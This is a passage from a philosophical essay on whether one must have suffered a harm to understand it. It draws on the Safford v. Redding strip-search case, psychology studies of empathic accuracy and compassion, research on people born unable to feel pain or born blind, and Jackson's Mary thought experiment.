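Education Week (2009) reported that when the Court heard arguments in April 2009, Justice Stephen Breyer was trying to work out why stripping to one's underclothes was "a major thing", since children do it when they change for gym. He may have been asking about a milder version of the events, in case Redding's lawyer couldn't prove the full version. But he also drew on his own childhood, recalling that he and his classmates undressed for gym every day when he was 8 or 10 or 12, in a remark quoted in Christopher E. Smith's casebook *Criminal Procedure* (2022). The casebook also quotes the journalist Dahlia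 Lithwick, who concluded from the argument that the Court would rule against Redding.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only woman on the Court, took the unusual step of commenting before the ruling. "They have never been a 13-year-old girl," she told USA Today of her colleagues (ABC News, *Ginsburg*, 2009). She added that she thought some of them had not "quite understood".

In June, the Court held by eight votes to one that the search was unconstitutional. Breyer was in the majority, and Justice Clarence Thomas disagreed on that point.

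One can read this as a victory for second-hand understanding, roughly as the Los Angeles Times' *Strip searches and sexism* (2009) did when it observed that the near-unanimity had proved Ginsburg's fears wrong. Seven men had agreed with her about something that had never happened to them. Justice David Souter, who wrote the opinion, relied on what other people had reported. He cited Redding's own description of the search as embarrassing, frightening and humiliating, and a brief from social workers that set out the consistent experiences of other young people whom officials had searched in this way. He also answered the comparison with changing for gym, writing that children who do so are getting ready to play, whereas a child who undresses for a search is responding to an accusation.

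The case also supports the opposite reading. At the argument, the men looked to their own schooldays and some missed the point, while Ginsburg, the only justice who had been a 13-year-old girl, saw it immediately. *Did A Wise Woman Justice Change The Outcome Of Safford v. Redding?* (The Faculty Lounge, 2009) raises the question of whether the other justices might have been incapable of reaching the better conclusion without her. Interviewed for Bazelon's *The Place of Women on the Court* (2009), Ginsburg said she thought many of the male justices "first thought of their own reaction". They made the same mistake as the cunning man in the *Republic*, judging Redding by a pattern in themselves that did not fit her.

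The justices discuss cases in private, so nobody outside the Court can say whether Ginsburg changed any votes. At least one of the men, Justice John Paul Stevens, didn't need her help. In the 1985 case, eight years before she joined the Court, he had quoted with approval an appeals court's remark that it doesn't take a constitutional scholar to see a nude search of a 13-year-old as a serious invasion of her rights.

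Even if Ginsburg did persuade the others, they learned about the harm second-hand, from her. She may have been extending her own experience too. She said that 13 is a very sensitive age for a girl, but didn't claim to have been strip-searched herself. The two readings disagree about whether people with no experience close to a harm will take reports of it seriously when nobody with closer experience is there to insist that they do.

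Ginsburg's other remarks to Bazelon don't fully support either side. She was "very doubtful" about research suggesting that male and female judges vote differently, yet she expected more women on the bench to change the results of some discrimination cases, because women would "relate to their own experiences". She also discussed Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who had once dismissed sex-discrimination claims but in 2003 wrote an opinion on family leave that recognized how stereotypes about domestic work hold women back. Ginsburg suspected that part of the reason was his daughter's divorce, after which he felt responsible for his granddaughters and began to notice things he might otherwise have missed. If she was right, Rehnquist needed to see harm affect someone close to him, but he didn't need to suffer it himself.

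We can't tell from the ruling how vividly the men in the majority imagined the search. One of them might have accepted the social workers' evidence and worked out what followed from it without feeling anything, and that might have been enough to decide whether the search was lawful. In her separate opinion, Ginsburg included details that Souter left out. The assistant principal had made Redding sit outside his office for more than two hours afterwards and had never tried to call her parent. Ginsburg and Stevens would have let Redding's case against him go ahead, but the other seven justices gave him immunity. They disagreed about how clear the law had been in 2003, so the split isn't good evidence that the seven took the harm less seriously.

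### What the examples establish

Some male obstetricians are good at their work, so a person can respond well to a harm that he has not suffered and could not suffer. This refutes any vulnerability account that requires someone to have suffered the same harm, or even to be capable of suffering it.

In Plato, Socrates claims that physicians who had suffered every disease would be the *most* skilled. An excellent doctor who has never been seriously ill doesn't refute this, because she might have been even better if she had. The examples also don't show that experience always helps, since Breyer's memories of changing for gym seem to have made it harder for him to see Redding's humiliation.

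The examples also don't show whether a person must have been hurt in some way to understand harm at all, because every doctor and judge in them has been. They learned much of what they know from patients, victims and colleagues, but none of them had to learn from other people that being hurt is bad.

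## Do people judge a harm better for having suffered it?

People who have suffered a similar harm often feel more concern for a sufferer, but they don't seem to be better at telling what the sufferer feels. Psychologists have tested this in studies of new mothers, former victims of bullying and people who have been out of work. In some studies, people with similar experience were worse at telling what the sufferer felt, and they could be harsher than others on anyone who failed to cope. The evidence on doctors, counsellors and judges is less direct, because it comes from records of deaths, treatments and votes, where many things besides experience differ.

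### Reading another person's feelings

Motherhood is a convenient test because women can be grouped by how close they are to the experience. In a 2010 study, Hodges and colleagues showed videotapes of new mothers to 20 women without children, 20 who were expecting their first baby and 20 who had just had one. The closer a woman's own experience was to the mothers', the more concern she expressed for them, and the more empathy the mothers found in her responses. But experience made no difference to empathic accuracy, which is how closely a guess about someone's thoughts or feelings matches that person's own report. The new mothers who watched the tapes also tended to project their own experiences onto the women in them, which is roughly what Ginsburg thought her colleagues had done with Savana Redding.

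With only 20 women in a group, the study by Hodges and colleagues could reliably detect only a large difference in accuracy, so it could have missed a moderate benefit of experience. In *Different faces of empathy*, Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2020) also point to the small sample and add that Hodges and colleagues estimated accuracy without criteria fixed in advance. They knew of no other direct test before their own.

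A later experiment suggests how women without children might have done as well as mothers. In *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy*, 161 people tried to infer the thoughts of several new mothers. Their guesses were more accurate when they fitted the stereotype of a new mother, particularly if the mother's actual thoughts fitted it too. A stereotype here is a general belief about a group, perhaps that new mothers are exhausted and worry about feeding, and a woman can learn it from her sister without having a baby herself.

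Israelashvili and colleagues expected similar experience to help people judge another person's emotions. They ran four online studies in which about 800 Americans watched videos of young women describing painful experiences of their own, such as a cheating partner or a parent's illness. After each video, participants rated how strongly the woman felt each of ten emotions, including anger, fear and guilt, and the researchers compared these ratings with the woman's own. Participants also said how familiar they were with that kind of experience.

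The more familiar participants were with the speaker's experience, the less accurately they read the speaker's emotions. The pooled correlation across the four studies was −0.37, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. The result held up with a second set of videos, and the researchers registered their predictions in advance for the last two studies. In the fourth, they also asked participants how they felt after watching. People with similar experience felt more distressed, which was associated with lower accuracy. They also felt more concern, which was associated with slightly higher accuracy, but the effect through distress was about three times as large. The researchers think that when a woman talks about a cheating partner, some listeners are reminded of their own and attend to themselves instead of her. A study by Kang, described in Mindful, fits this explanation.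 Participants who had shared the speaker's experience were worse at reading the speaker's emotions and at recalling the facts of the story.

It seems fairly safe to conclude from this result that having been through something gives no clear advantage in reading other people's feelings about it, but it is less certain that it is a handicap. Nobody can assign people at random to have had a cheating partner, so something else about those who had might explain their lower scores. The question about familiarity was also loose. In the first study, it gave as examples that the event had happened to the participant "or to someone I know", which grouped people who had suffered the event with people who only knew someone who had. Careless participants could also have produced the correlation. Someone who clicked at random would report middling familiarity, which was above the average in all four studies,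 and would also get the emotions wrong. The researchers screened out the least attentive participants only in the last two studies.

Most people believe that having had a similar experience helps. When Israelashvili and colleagues asked participants in the last two studies, 77% and 81% said that it makes people more accurate at understanding another person's emotional state.

### Harshness toward people who don't cope

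Older studies suggest that people who have suffered a harm feel more concern for others who suffer it. Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015), in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, review studies in which adults who had acne when young felt more compassion for an adolescent with acne, and people abused as children said they would be more likely to step in if they saw a child being abused. Ruttan and colleagues accept these findings, but they predicted that people who had been through a hardship would feel less compassion than people who hadn't for someone who fails to cope with it.

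There are two reasons why someone who has got over a hardship may judge others harshly for struggling with it. A woman who has got over a divorce can remember that she was distraught, but she can't bring back the feeling, so she underestimates how strongly it drove what she did. Psychologists call this the hot-cold empathy gap, and they have found it for hunger, fear, fatigue and pain. The divorced woman also knows that she managed. Both make her divorce seem easier to get through than it was, so a colleague who breaks down at work over his own divorce looks weak to her.

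To test this, Ruttan and colleagues recruited 54 people in and around Chicago who had signed up for a polar plunge, an organized dip in icy water. They randomly assigned each person to answer questions either just before plunging or within a week afterward. Everyone read about Pat, who joins a plunge team, waits in the winter air in his swimming trunks, and leaves without going in. On a scale from 1 to 7, compassion toward Pat averaged 4.6 among those who had not yet plunged and 3.5 among those who had. Contempt averaged 1.9 and 3.0. Psychologists often express such gaps as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Here *d* was 0.65 for compassion and 0.79 for contempt; by convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

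Perhaps the plunge was less bad than it looks, and those who had done it knew this. The second study addressed this by adding a group who were still tired from the ordeal. Ruttan and colleagues randomly assigned 135 students to three groups. One group spent 20 minutes memorizing nine-digit numbers and then, still tired, judged an employee who had given up on the same test. Another took the test but judged the employee a week later, and the third never took the test. In a third study, 227 Americans who were unemployed, had once been or had never been read about a man who can't find work and starts selling drugs.

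| Average rating | Never been through it | Going through it now | Been through it before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence of the employee who gave up (0–100) | 47.4 | 54.3 | 41.9 |
| Willingness to rehire him or her (1–7) | 4.7 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Compassion for the man selling drugs (1–7) | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Agreement that unemployment is hard to overcome (1–7) | 5.0 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

The students still tired from the test were the most lenient, though they should have been harsh too if taking it had merely taught students that it was easy. Ruttan and colleagues compared people who had been through the ordeal with the other two groups combined. Only the comparison with people who had never been through it tests whether experience helps, and that gap is only about half as large as the gap with people in the middle of it. So these two studies show more clearly that sympathy fades after an ordeal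 than that it falls below its original level.

A fourth study, of 323 people, made that comparison directly. Some participants read about a bullied boy who injures his tormentors and several bystanders, and others read about a bullied boy who keeps enduring it. Participants who had been bullied felt less compassion for the violent boy than the other participants did (4.9 against 5.4). They felt slightly more for the boy who endured (6.0 against 5.7), but that difference could easily be due to chance. When the violence came from grief over a dead sibling, having been bullied made no difference. Ruttan and colleagues predicted this pattern, but several of the statistical tests narrowly passed or narrowly missed the usual threshold.

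These studies measure how much sympathy people felt, but there is no independent standard for how much they should have felt. Someone who was bullied for years without hurting anybody may be right to judge the violent boy severely, because she knows that he could have refrained. She may also have forgotten how close she came to hurting someone herself. The tired students knew best how the test felt, but being tired may have made them too generous to the employee.

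Repetition can have a similar effect to survival. Ruttan and colleagues describe research by Campbell and others in which people who had heard a joke many times became worse at predicting how funny it would seem to someone hearing it fresh, because they didn't allow for how much their own reaction had faded. Campbell applied the finding to parents, telling Granados (2014, *More experiences make people less empathetic to the inexperienced, study finds*) that having had their own first heartbreak doesn't mean they know how a teenager will experience hers. If he is right, a doctor's second-hand knowledge could become less reliable in the same way, since a diagnosis she has given a thousand times is new to each patient.

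The plunge results fit Aristotle and Rousseau surprisingly well. Both tied pity to the expectation of suffering, and the people with the most compassion for Pat had yet to enter the icy water. This suggests that facing a harm fosters compassion more than having come through it does. But Aristotle also lists people who have survived suffering among those who feel pity, whereas Ruttan's survivors felt less pity for someone who gave up.

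### Imagining against asking

Adam Smith thought that we understand other people by imagining ourselves as them. Eyal, Steffel and Epley's *Perspective Mistaking* (2018) tested whether doing this on purpose helps people judge others more accurately. In 25 experiments, participants tried to identify emotions from photographs of faces, eyes or postures, spot fake smiles and lies, or predict what a stranger, friend or spouse would like or think. One group was told to put themselves in the other person's shoes "as if you were that person", and a control group was not.

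The people told to imagine being someone else were slightly less accurate overall (*d* = −0.23). Few of the individual experiments showed a clear drop, so the main finding is that the instruction didn't help. In the first 15 experiments, participants given the instruction did report trying harder to take the other person's perspective. Their guesses also tended to be less self-centred, but what they used in place of their own view was no more accurate. In one experiment, Eyal and colleagues told a group to consult their own feelings, and that group did worse than the controls.

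This shows that imagining more, without more information, doesn't improve the answer. It doesn't show that imagination is useless, since people in the control groups presumably did some imagining without being told to. Smith himself noticed that when we hear a man wailing, we first ask what has happened to him.

In the last experiment, Eyal and colleagues recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average, and had one partner predict how strongly the other would agree with each of 20 statements. Some of the predictors first spent about five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about either all or half of the statements. A control group used whatever method they liked.

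The controls got 4.9 of the 20 answers exactly right. Those who had imagined their partner's day got 4.0, and those who had asked about every statement got 8.6. People who had asked about only half the statements scored in between and improved only on the statements they had discussed. Yet those who had asked were hardly more confident than the others. On average, participants in every group believed they had got at least 12 right.

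Asking people for their opinions obviously helps one predict them, but the predictors didn't notice how much it helped, and even after ten years together they had a lot left to ask. The experiment may understate how much asking can help when the subject is a harm, because the researchers chose unrelated statements, so an answer about one gave no clue to the next. When the obstetrician's patient told him about her last birth, that one answer explained both her silence and her fear. Asking only works with people who can answer, which rules out infants and some very ill patients.

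### Counsellors and doctors

Addiction treatment has long employed people who were once addicted, so it offers a rare chance to compare professionals who have suffered the harm they treat with those who haven't. In a 2000 review of 16 reports on counsellors of both kinds, clients did no better with one kind than with the other, and didn't see either kind as more effective. The two kinds did use different methods.

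Having been addicted may still help a counsellor treat addiction, even if counsellors without that history get equal results. A counsellor in recovery may recognise the excuses from having made them, while one who was never addicted may have longer training, and these advantages could offset each other. Still, if personal experience of addiction were essential to treating it well, the counsellors without it should have had visibly worse results.

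Research on heart attacks offers more data but a looser comparison. *Patient-physician gender concordance and increased mortality among female heart attack patients* (Greenwood, Carnahan and Huang, 2018) covers every heart-attack patient admitted to Florida hospitals between 1991 and 2010. Women were more likely to die if their physician was a man. When the physician was a woman, male and female patients had similar outcomes.

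The effect is easy to exaggerate. Harvard Magazine's *Why Are Women More Likely to Survive Heart Attacks* reports that 11.9% of all patients died, and that having a physician of the same sex lowered this risk by a relative 5.4%. That is about six deaths per thousand patients, which adds up to many deaths across a state over 20 years, though no single doctor would notice it. The magazine also reports that 13.4% of women treated by men died, a rate 12% higher than the average for all patients. But that average includes men, so the comparison mixes the effect of the physician with whatever else makes heart attacks different in women.

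Greenwood and colleagues compared male and female physicians, not physicians who had and hadn't had heart attacks. Presumably few in either group had had one, and men can have them too. The female physicians shared a sex and a social position with their female patients, but it isn't obvious how that saved lives. Greenwood suggests two explanations in AJMC's *Women more likely to survive heart attacks when treated by female physicians*. Women's heart attacks often have atypical symptoms, which female physicians may be better at picking up, and women may find it easier to speak up for themselves to another woman. If the second explanation is right, the female physician may be no more perceptive than her male colleague, but her patient tells her more.

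The male physicians also did better with female patients if they had treated more of them. Olin Business School's *Olin study* (2018) reports that women had better odds with male doctors who had many female colleagues in the emergency department, though still not as good as with a female physician. This looks like second-hand learning, since treating women doesn't give a man the experience of having a woman's body. But doctors who learn about a harm from patients learn partly by making mistakes in treating them, and Huang, in TCTMD's *Women With Acute MI More Likely to Survive*, asks what harm women suffered while these men were learning.

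These findings come from hospital records, not an experiment, so they may have other explanations. For example, men who work alongside many women may work in better hospitals. Huang notes that patients can't simply demand a female physician when they arrive with a heart attack, which makes it less likely that healthier women were choosing female doctors. The records also attribute each result to one physician, and HCPLive's *Women more likely to survive heart attacks with a female doctor* mentions that the researchers did not analyse the role of residents, nurses and other doctors. Some male doctors may have had good results because a nurse noticed what they had missed.

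### Judges with daughters

Ginsburg suspected that Chief Justice Rehnquist came to see discrimination differently after his daughter's divorce. One judge's story can't show that, and comparing judges by their friends wouldn't help much, because a judge with feminist friends may have been a feminist first. But judges don't choose their children's sex. Glynn and Sen (2015), in *Identifying Judicial Empathy*, used this as a natural experiment on the US Courts of Appeals, the federal courts just below the Supreme Court. They compared judges who had the same number of children, because people with large families are more likely to have at least one daughter and may also hold different views.

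Judges with daughters voted in a more feminist direction on gender issues than judges who had only sons. The sample was about 2,500 votes by 224 judges, according to a news report reposted by Legalnaija. Above the Law, a legal news site, reports a 7% increase in the proportion of feminist votes among judges with at least one daughter, and a 16% increase among judges with one daughter as opposed to one son. Most of the effect came from judges appointed by Republican presidents.

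Glynn and Sen conclude that empathy "may indeed be a component" in how judges decide cases. Sen's own explanation, in The Global Legal Post's *Judges with daughters more likely to rule in feminist direction*, is that judges who raise a daughter learn what it is like for a young woman to deal with matters such as equal pay and university admissions, which is closer to knowledge than to empathy. This could account for the party difference if Republican appointees had more to learn, or if they voted in a feminist direction less often to begin with and so could shift further.

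But a judge might also have already known the facts and cared about them only when he could picture his daughter as the plaintiff. Or he might have been acting in his daughter's interest, since a precedent on equal pay could one day help her. *Identifying Judicial Empathy* acknowledges critics' worry that personal relationships sway judges through "other kinds of attachments" as well as through empathy.

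The votes fit all of these explanations. Cases that would hardly ever affect a judge's own daughter, such as complaints by women in prison, could help separate them. Having a daughter should change a judge's votes in those cases if it taught the judge something general about how institutions treat women, but not if it only gave the judge a stake in the outcome. Even then, the comparison is between daughters and sons, so part of the gap could come from sons moving their parents' votes the other way. The study also shows only that family life changes how judges decide, not that it makes them decide better, because a feminist vote isn't always the correct one.

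The case of a father who rules differently because of his daughter supports the objector, as Rehnquist's does. The support is weaker if he was moved by his own stake, since a harm to his daughter would also harm him. A being with nobody to lose would have no such stake.

### Accuracy, concern and trust

In these studies, information from the person concerned improves accuracy most. Having suffered the same thing hasn't reliably helped. But the tests only asked people to name emotions or predict opinions, usually after telling them whom to watch. In the clinic, the hard part may be noticing that anything is wrong. A doctor who has had chemotherapy might be the first to wonder why a patient has come in with her coat open, and none of these experiments would have detected that advantage.

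Having suffered something similar seems to make people more concerned about a sufferer, at least one who is coping. The effect is least dependable when the sufferer is behaving badly or not coping, and those may be the people who most need support.

People also expect someone who has been through the same hardship to deserve more trust. Ruttan and colleagues asked 112 people which teacher the violent boy should approach if he wanted a lenient punishment, one who had overcome bullying as a teenager or one who had never experienced it. Ninety-nine chose the teacher who had overcome it. If the study on bullying is right, they chose the wrong teacher. People who had actually been treated by addiction counsellors saw no difference in effectiveness between counsellors who had been addicted and those who hadn't.

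Trust could still improve accuracy indirectly, by getting people to talk. A patient may tell a fellow sufferer things she wouldn't tell anyone else, and he could judge her harm better because of what she told him. But he may also fail to ask because he thinks he already knows. We would need studies of real conversations to find out which happens more often.

Every participant in this research could be harmed, and almost certainly had been. The childless women who watched new mothers had been tired, frightened and in pain at some time, and so had the judges with sons. The studies therefore compare people who have suffered a particular harm with people who have suffered other harms. If having suffered one harm rather than another gives little advantage in reading people, that could be because any experience of pain is enough, as Véliz holds, or because none is needed. People born unable to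 feel pain are a better test of which explanation is right.

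## Can people who have never felt pain recognise it in others?

A few people are born unable to feel bodily pain, a condition called congenital insensitivity to pain. Someone who has it can feel a pin touching her skin, but the pin doesn't hurt. The case report *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* distinguishes this condition from indifference to pain, in which the signals travel normally but the person is unconcerned about them. Several rare genetic faults cause the insensitivity. According to *Congenital Pain-Insensitivity Syndromes in Perioperative Anesthesia and Analgesic Target Identification*, some patients lack the thin sensory fibres that carry pain. *A Systematic Review of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain, a Rare Disease* describes others in whom a faulty gene disables a channel that nerve cells need to start a pain signal and pass it on.

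The condition is dangerous. Affected children bite their own tongues and fingers, burn themselves and break bones, and *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* notes that these injuries help to shorten their lives. Because people with the condition are injured so often without feeling it, they offer the closest test there is of whether someone must have felt a kind of harm to understand it. ("Never felt pain" may be slightly too strong. The first such person in the medical literature, described in 1932, apparently did have headaches.)

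### Words, faces and falls

In *Is pain the price of empathy?*, Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) gave three tests to twelve patients with the condition and to a control group who feel pain normally. *Misery and Empathy* (Neurocritic, 2006), a blog post that quotes the paper, describes how the researchers confirmed the diagnosis. They pricked, pinched and pressed the patients' limbs and faces and applied temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius. None of the patients grimaced or pulled away.

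In one test, participants read short descriptions of events, such as getting a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, and rated from 1 to 10 how much each would hurt another person. The patients' ratings did not differ from the controls'. In another, participants judged pain from facial expressions, and the two groups again gave very similar answers.

For the remaining test, the researchers used clips of accidents from the website Stupidvideos.com, including a skateboarder landing back first, a woman falling forward on a treadmill and a gymnast dropping from the horizontal bar. Viewers could not see the injured people's faces or hear them cry out. The patients rated these injuries as significantly less painful than the controls did. Their ratings also varied more, and the clips upset them less.

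A person can do well on the first two tests if they have paid attention to other people. A girl who has never felt pain has heard her brother complain about the dentist and has seen his face when he stubs his toe. The clips give her neither words nor a face, so she has to infer the pain herself. This is closer to what a doctor does when a patient comes in with her coat open and doesn't mention her hands.

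It is less obvious why the patients could rate a described accident but not a filmed one, since neither shows a face. Perhaps they had heard people say how painful it is to have a tooth drilled without a painkiller, so they knew to rate it highly, but nobody had told them how painful the particular landing in the film was. Their own falls didn't hurt, so they may also have wrongly assumed that the gymnast's experience was like theirs, as Justice Breyer seems to have done with Savana Redding. The study can't confirm either explanation.

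The clips also lack an independent measure of how much pain the people in them felt. The researchers could compare the patients' ratings with the controls', but presumably not with the skateboarder's own. The controls have had painful falls, so their estimates are probably closer to the truth, but they could be too high.

The researchers also measured everyone's affective empathy with a questionnaire, and patients and controls had similar scores. The more empathic patients saw more pain, both in the faces and in the accidents. Among the controls, empathy scores had no such connection with pain ratings. Perhaps a control can judge a fall by remembering his own, even if he doesn't much care about the person falling, whereas a patient has to take an interest in that person.

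That explanation is tentative because it rests on only twelve patients. A correlation among twelve people has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and one or two unusual patients can produce one that large. People who describe themselves as easily moved might also rate everything highly, though the controls should then have shown the same pattern. The small sample also weakens the first two tests, because the patients could have been moderately worse at reading faces without the researchers detecting it.

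Danziger and colleagues contrast their results with *Ingenious Pain*, a novel by Andrew Miller whose hero, born unable to feel pain, becomes a skilled but unfeeling surgeon. They conclude that someone without normal experience of pain can perceive and empathise with other people's pain, but may greatly underestimate it when emotional cues are missing, unless he is empathic enough to compensate. A surgeon like Miller's might recognise pain in patients who scream but miss it in the woman who says "fine" to everything.

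### Brain responses to other people's pain

Danziger then studied brain activity. Earlier studies had found that some of the same regions become active when people are in pain and when they see someone else in pain. One explanation is "mirror matching", in which the observer's brain uses its own pain circuits to simulate the other person's pain. This resembles Adam Smith's idea that imagination copies the impressions of our own senses. If mirror matching is right, those regions should respond less in people who have never felt pain, because they have nothing to copy.

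In the experiment, published in 2009 with Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron, 13 patients and 13 healthy controls lay in an MRI scanner. CORDIS's *Brain-imaging technique can be used to assess empathy* reports that they looked at pictures of body parts in painful situations and, in a second experiment, at faces expressing pain. The researchers told them to imagine how the person in each picture felt, and expected the patients to show less activity in two regions thought to mirror pain, the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex.

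The patients' responses in both regions were normal, although Danziger says in *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine* (Science News) that his team had expected otherwise. The team concluded that these regions may register how distressing a sight is rather than replay the observer's own pain. Jarrett (2009) points out in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* that the same regions also respond to grief and social exclusion, so the patients may have been drawing on emotional pain they had felt.

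The two groups differed in other ways. In the controls, but not the patients, greater activity in these regions went with greater bodily arousal. The patients also seemed to depend more on midline brain regions that help people take another person's perspective. In patients with higher empathy scores, some of these midline regions responded more strongly, with part of the prefrontal cortex responding to the injured body parts and part of the posterior cingulate cortex to the faces. In the controls, empathy was little related to activity there. Danziger thinks the patients have to do "emotional work" to understand someone's pain, and that for them it is "far from automatic".

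If these patients have to make an effort to imagine another person's pain, one who is tired or dislikes the injured person might not bother, while someone with ordinary pain would still flinch. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because the researchers told everyone to imagine the other person's feelings. It also can't show that the patients imagined those feelings correctly, because activity in a brain region that responds to many kinds of distress doesn't reveal what someone is imagining. The scanner couldn't measure the amygdala, which is important for emotion, because nearby bone interfered with the signal. Danziger says a mirror system for pain could still exist there.

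Later writers have drawn conflicting conclusions from such patients. *The Anatomy of Suffering* describes them as having "blunted responses to empathic pain", and uses this as evidence that feeling pain and feeling it for others overlap. *Pain suffering and the self* emphasizes that images of injury distress them even though their bodies never send them pain signals. Both views have some support. The patients reacted less strongly than controls to the filmed accidents, but their brains responded normally in the main regions studied when they were told to imagine the victim's feelings.

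### What people born blind know about animals

Research on blindness shows more clearly how people learn about something they can't sense, because the answers are easier to check. People blind from birth know a good deal about colour, for instance that red is more like orange than like blue. This counts against the view of the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who thought no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. On his view, a blind person told that marigolds are yellow might suppose that "yellow" meant their texture.

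In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) studied how blind people learn what animals look like. They tested 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. In one task, participants sorted cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour.

Blind people might learn what things look like by remembering what sighted people tell them, such as that elephants are grey. If so, they should know most about whatever is easiest to put into words. Kim and colleagues measured this ease by asking sighted participants to label their groups, then calculating how many different words they used and how much they agreed on them.

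| Feature | Ease of putting it into words (0–1) | Correlation between blind and sighted groups' sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

The two groups agreed least about colour, although it was the easiest feature to describe. Kim and colleagues think the blind participants mostly inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was. Their mistakes fit this explanation. Half of them said that hippos have fur, as most mammals do, while nearly all the sighted participants said skin. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while most sighted participants chose the parrot. Inference can also be more accurate than looking. Sharks have scales that are too fine to see easily, and 55% of the blind participants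 said that sharks have scales, as fish do, compared with 20% of the sighted.

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019) suggested in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* that blind people could also learn about appearance from patterns in which words occur together. These patterns carry information about appearance even when nobody states it, so a person might absorb it just by hearing a lot of talk. In a reply, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) defended the view that blind people infer what things look like, for example concluding that bears have fur because lions do. The two explanations are compatible, and under either one, blind people learn much more from language than the descriptions they have memorized.

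Locke's view would explain the weak result for colour differently. Blind people know shapes by touch, so they can extend that experience to shapes described to them, but they have never sensed a colour. This is much like the claim that a doctor understands her patients by extending her own experience of pain. Kim and colleagues accept that they can't fully rule out this explanation. Their own explanation is that an animal's colour has little to do with its kind. Polar bears, swans and sheep, for example, are all white.

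A later experiment with objects whose colours have a purpose helps to distinguish between these explanations. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various objects were likely to have. Both groups gave more colours to a book of fairy tales than to an instruction manual, and one blind participant explained that colours "grab a kid's attention". The estimates closely followed how useful colour was to the object, with correlations of 0.82 for the blind participants and 0.84 for the sighted. So people who have never seen colour can reason about it well when there is a reason for an object to have the colours it does, although estimating how many colours a book has doesn't require knowing how any of them looks.

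In the same way, people can work out some of what makes a harm bad without having suffered it. Someone who knows what a violinist does can infer that numb fingers will make it hard for her to play. How much something hurts is often harder to infer, because pain doesn't reliably match visible damage. A deep burn can hurt less than a shallow one because it destroys the nerves, and a kidney stone can be agonizing and leave no visible mark. An observer who has never felt pain will need people to tell her about cases like these.

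She may also have the information and not use it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Connolly and others in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour to group them. That is reasonable for someone who can't see colour. But a person who knows that falls hurt, and doesn't think of it when she sees one, could leave an injured man on the ground.

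### Other ways of being hurt

The patients in Danziger's studies could not feel bodily pain, but they had presumably been frightened, lonely or bereaved. If they understood a crushed finger by thinking of grief, they were still drawing on their own suffering, though of a different kind. Véliz could therefore say that they meet her condition of having a general sense of pain and pleasure, but the condition would then have to be very broad. She doubts that her moral zombie understands why it should stop stepping on someone's foot. A man with congenital insensitivity to pain has never felt physical pain, in his foot or anywhere else, but it would be strange to say that he doesn't understand why he should move. If he understands because he has grieved, Véliz needs to explain how grief helps him understand physical pain.

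He also had help from the people he grew up among, who winced, swore, took painkillers and told him to keep away from the stove. Because he felt no pain to warn him of injury, he had a practical reason to learn from their reactions. If everyone around him had been unable to feel pain too, he would have seen no one wince and heard no one talk about pain, and he might never have guessed that a fall could do anything worse than damage the body.

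Few people have never felt pain. The same neurologist led both studies, and some patients may have taken part in both. The tests measured how much pain the patients judged others to be in, not what they would do about it. The tests also did not examine whether a patient who felt pain for the first time would learn something that no description had taught him. Philosophers still dispute whether he would.

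The results count against the claim that people must have felt bodily pain to recognise it in others. They can't settle whether people need to have suffered in some other way, because the patients had. To test that, researchers would need someone who had never suffered at all, and they are unlikely to find such a person.

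## Can testimony teach what a harm is like and why it is bad?

Philosophers usually approach this question through a thought experiment that Frank Jackson published in 1982. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision from books and a black-and-white television. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Most people think she then learns what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that the physical facts can't be all the facts, so physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical, must be false.

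Hedda Hassel Mørch's *Phenomenal Knowledge Why* retells the story of Mary with pain instead of color. Mary knows everything about the physiology of pain but has never felt any, perhaps because she was born insensitive to it. She invents a cure and takes it, then burns her hand. She seems to learn what pain is like, and she may also learn why it is bad. A doctor or a judge has little professional need to know how red looks, but might well need to know why pain is bad.

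### The case against learning from stories

The philosopher David Lewis thought that nobody who hasn't smelled a skunk knows what the smell is like, and that no lessons, however thorough, could teach them. He allowed that neuroscience or magic might one day put a person into the right state without the smell. L. A. Paul takes a similar view in *Transformative Experience* (2014) and applies it to whole lives. She writes that a man who has always lived in a rich Western country cannot know what it is like to be an impoverished woman in Ethiopia, and that the woman, if she has never left her village, cannot know what it is like to be him.

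Many people write and read as if Lewis and Paul were wrong. In *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, Cath (2018) gives the example of Karl Marlantes, a veteran who wrote *What It Is Like to Go to War* for readers who have never fought, especially young people who might enlist and politicians who might send them to war. After the Australian footballer Adam Goodes suffered racist abuse, the Indigenous journalist Stan Grant wrote an article telling other Australians what such abuse is like.

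Readers may gain something from these works other than knowledge of what the experience is like. Paul suggests this in a footnote, but says it is hard to work out what they do gain. Cath suspects it will be hard to explain, on any such view, why people can have a duty to try to understand one another's lives.

His most useful example is Nancy Sherman, a philosopher who has interviewed hundreds of veterans about the traumas of war but has never been to war. It would be strange to say that she knows no more about what war is like than someone who has never thought about it, or that she knows it just as Marlantes does.

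### Knowing an answer and knowing it first-hand

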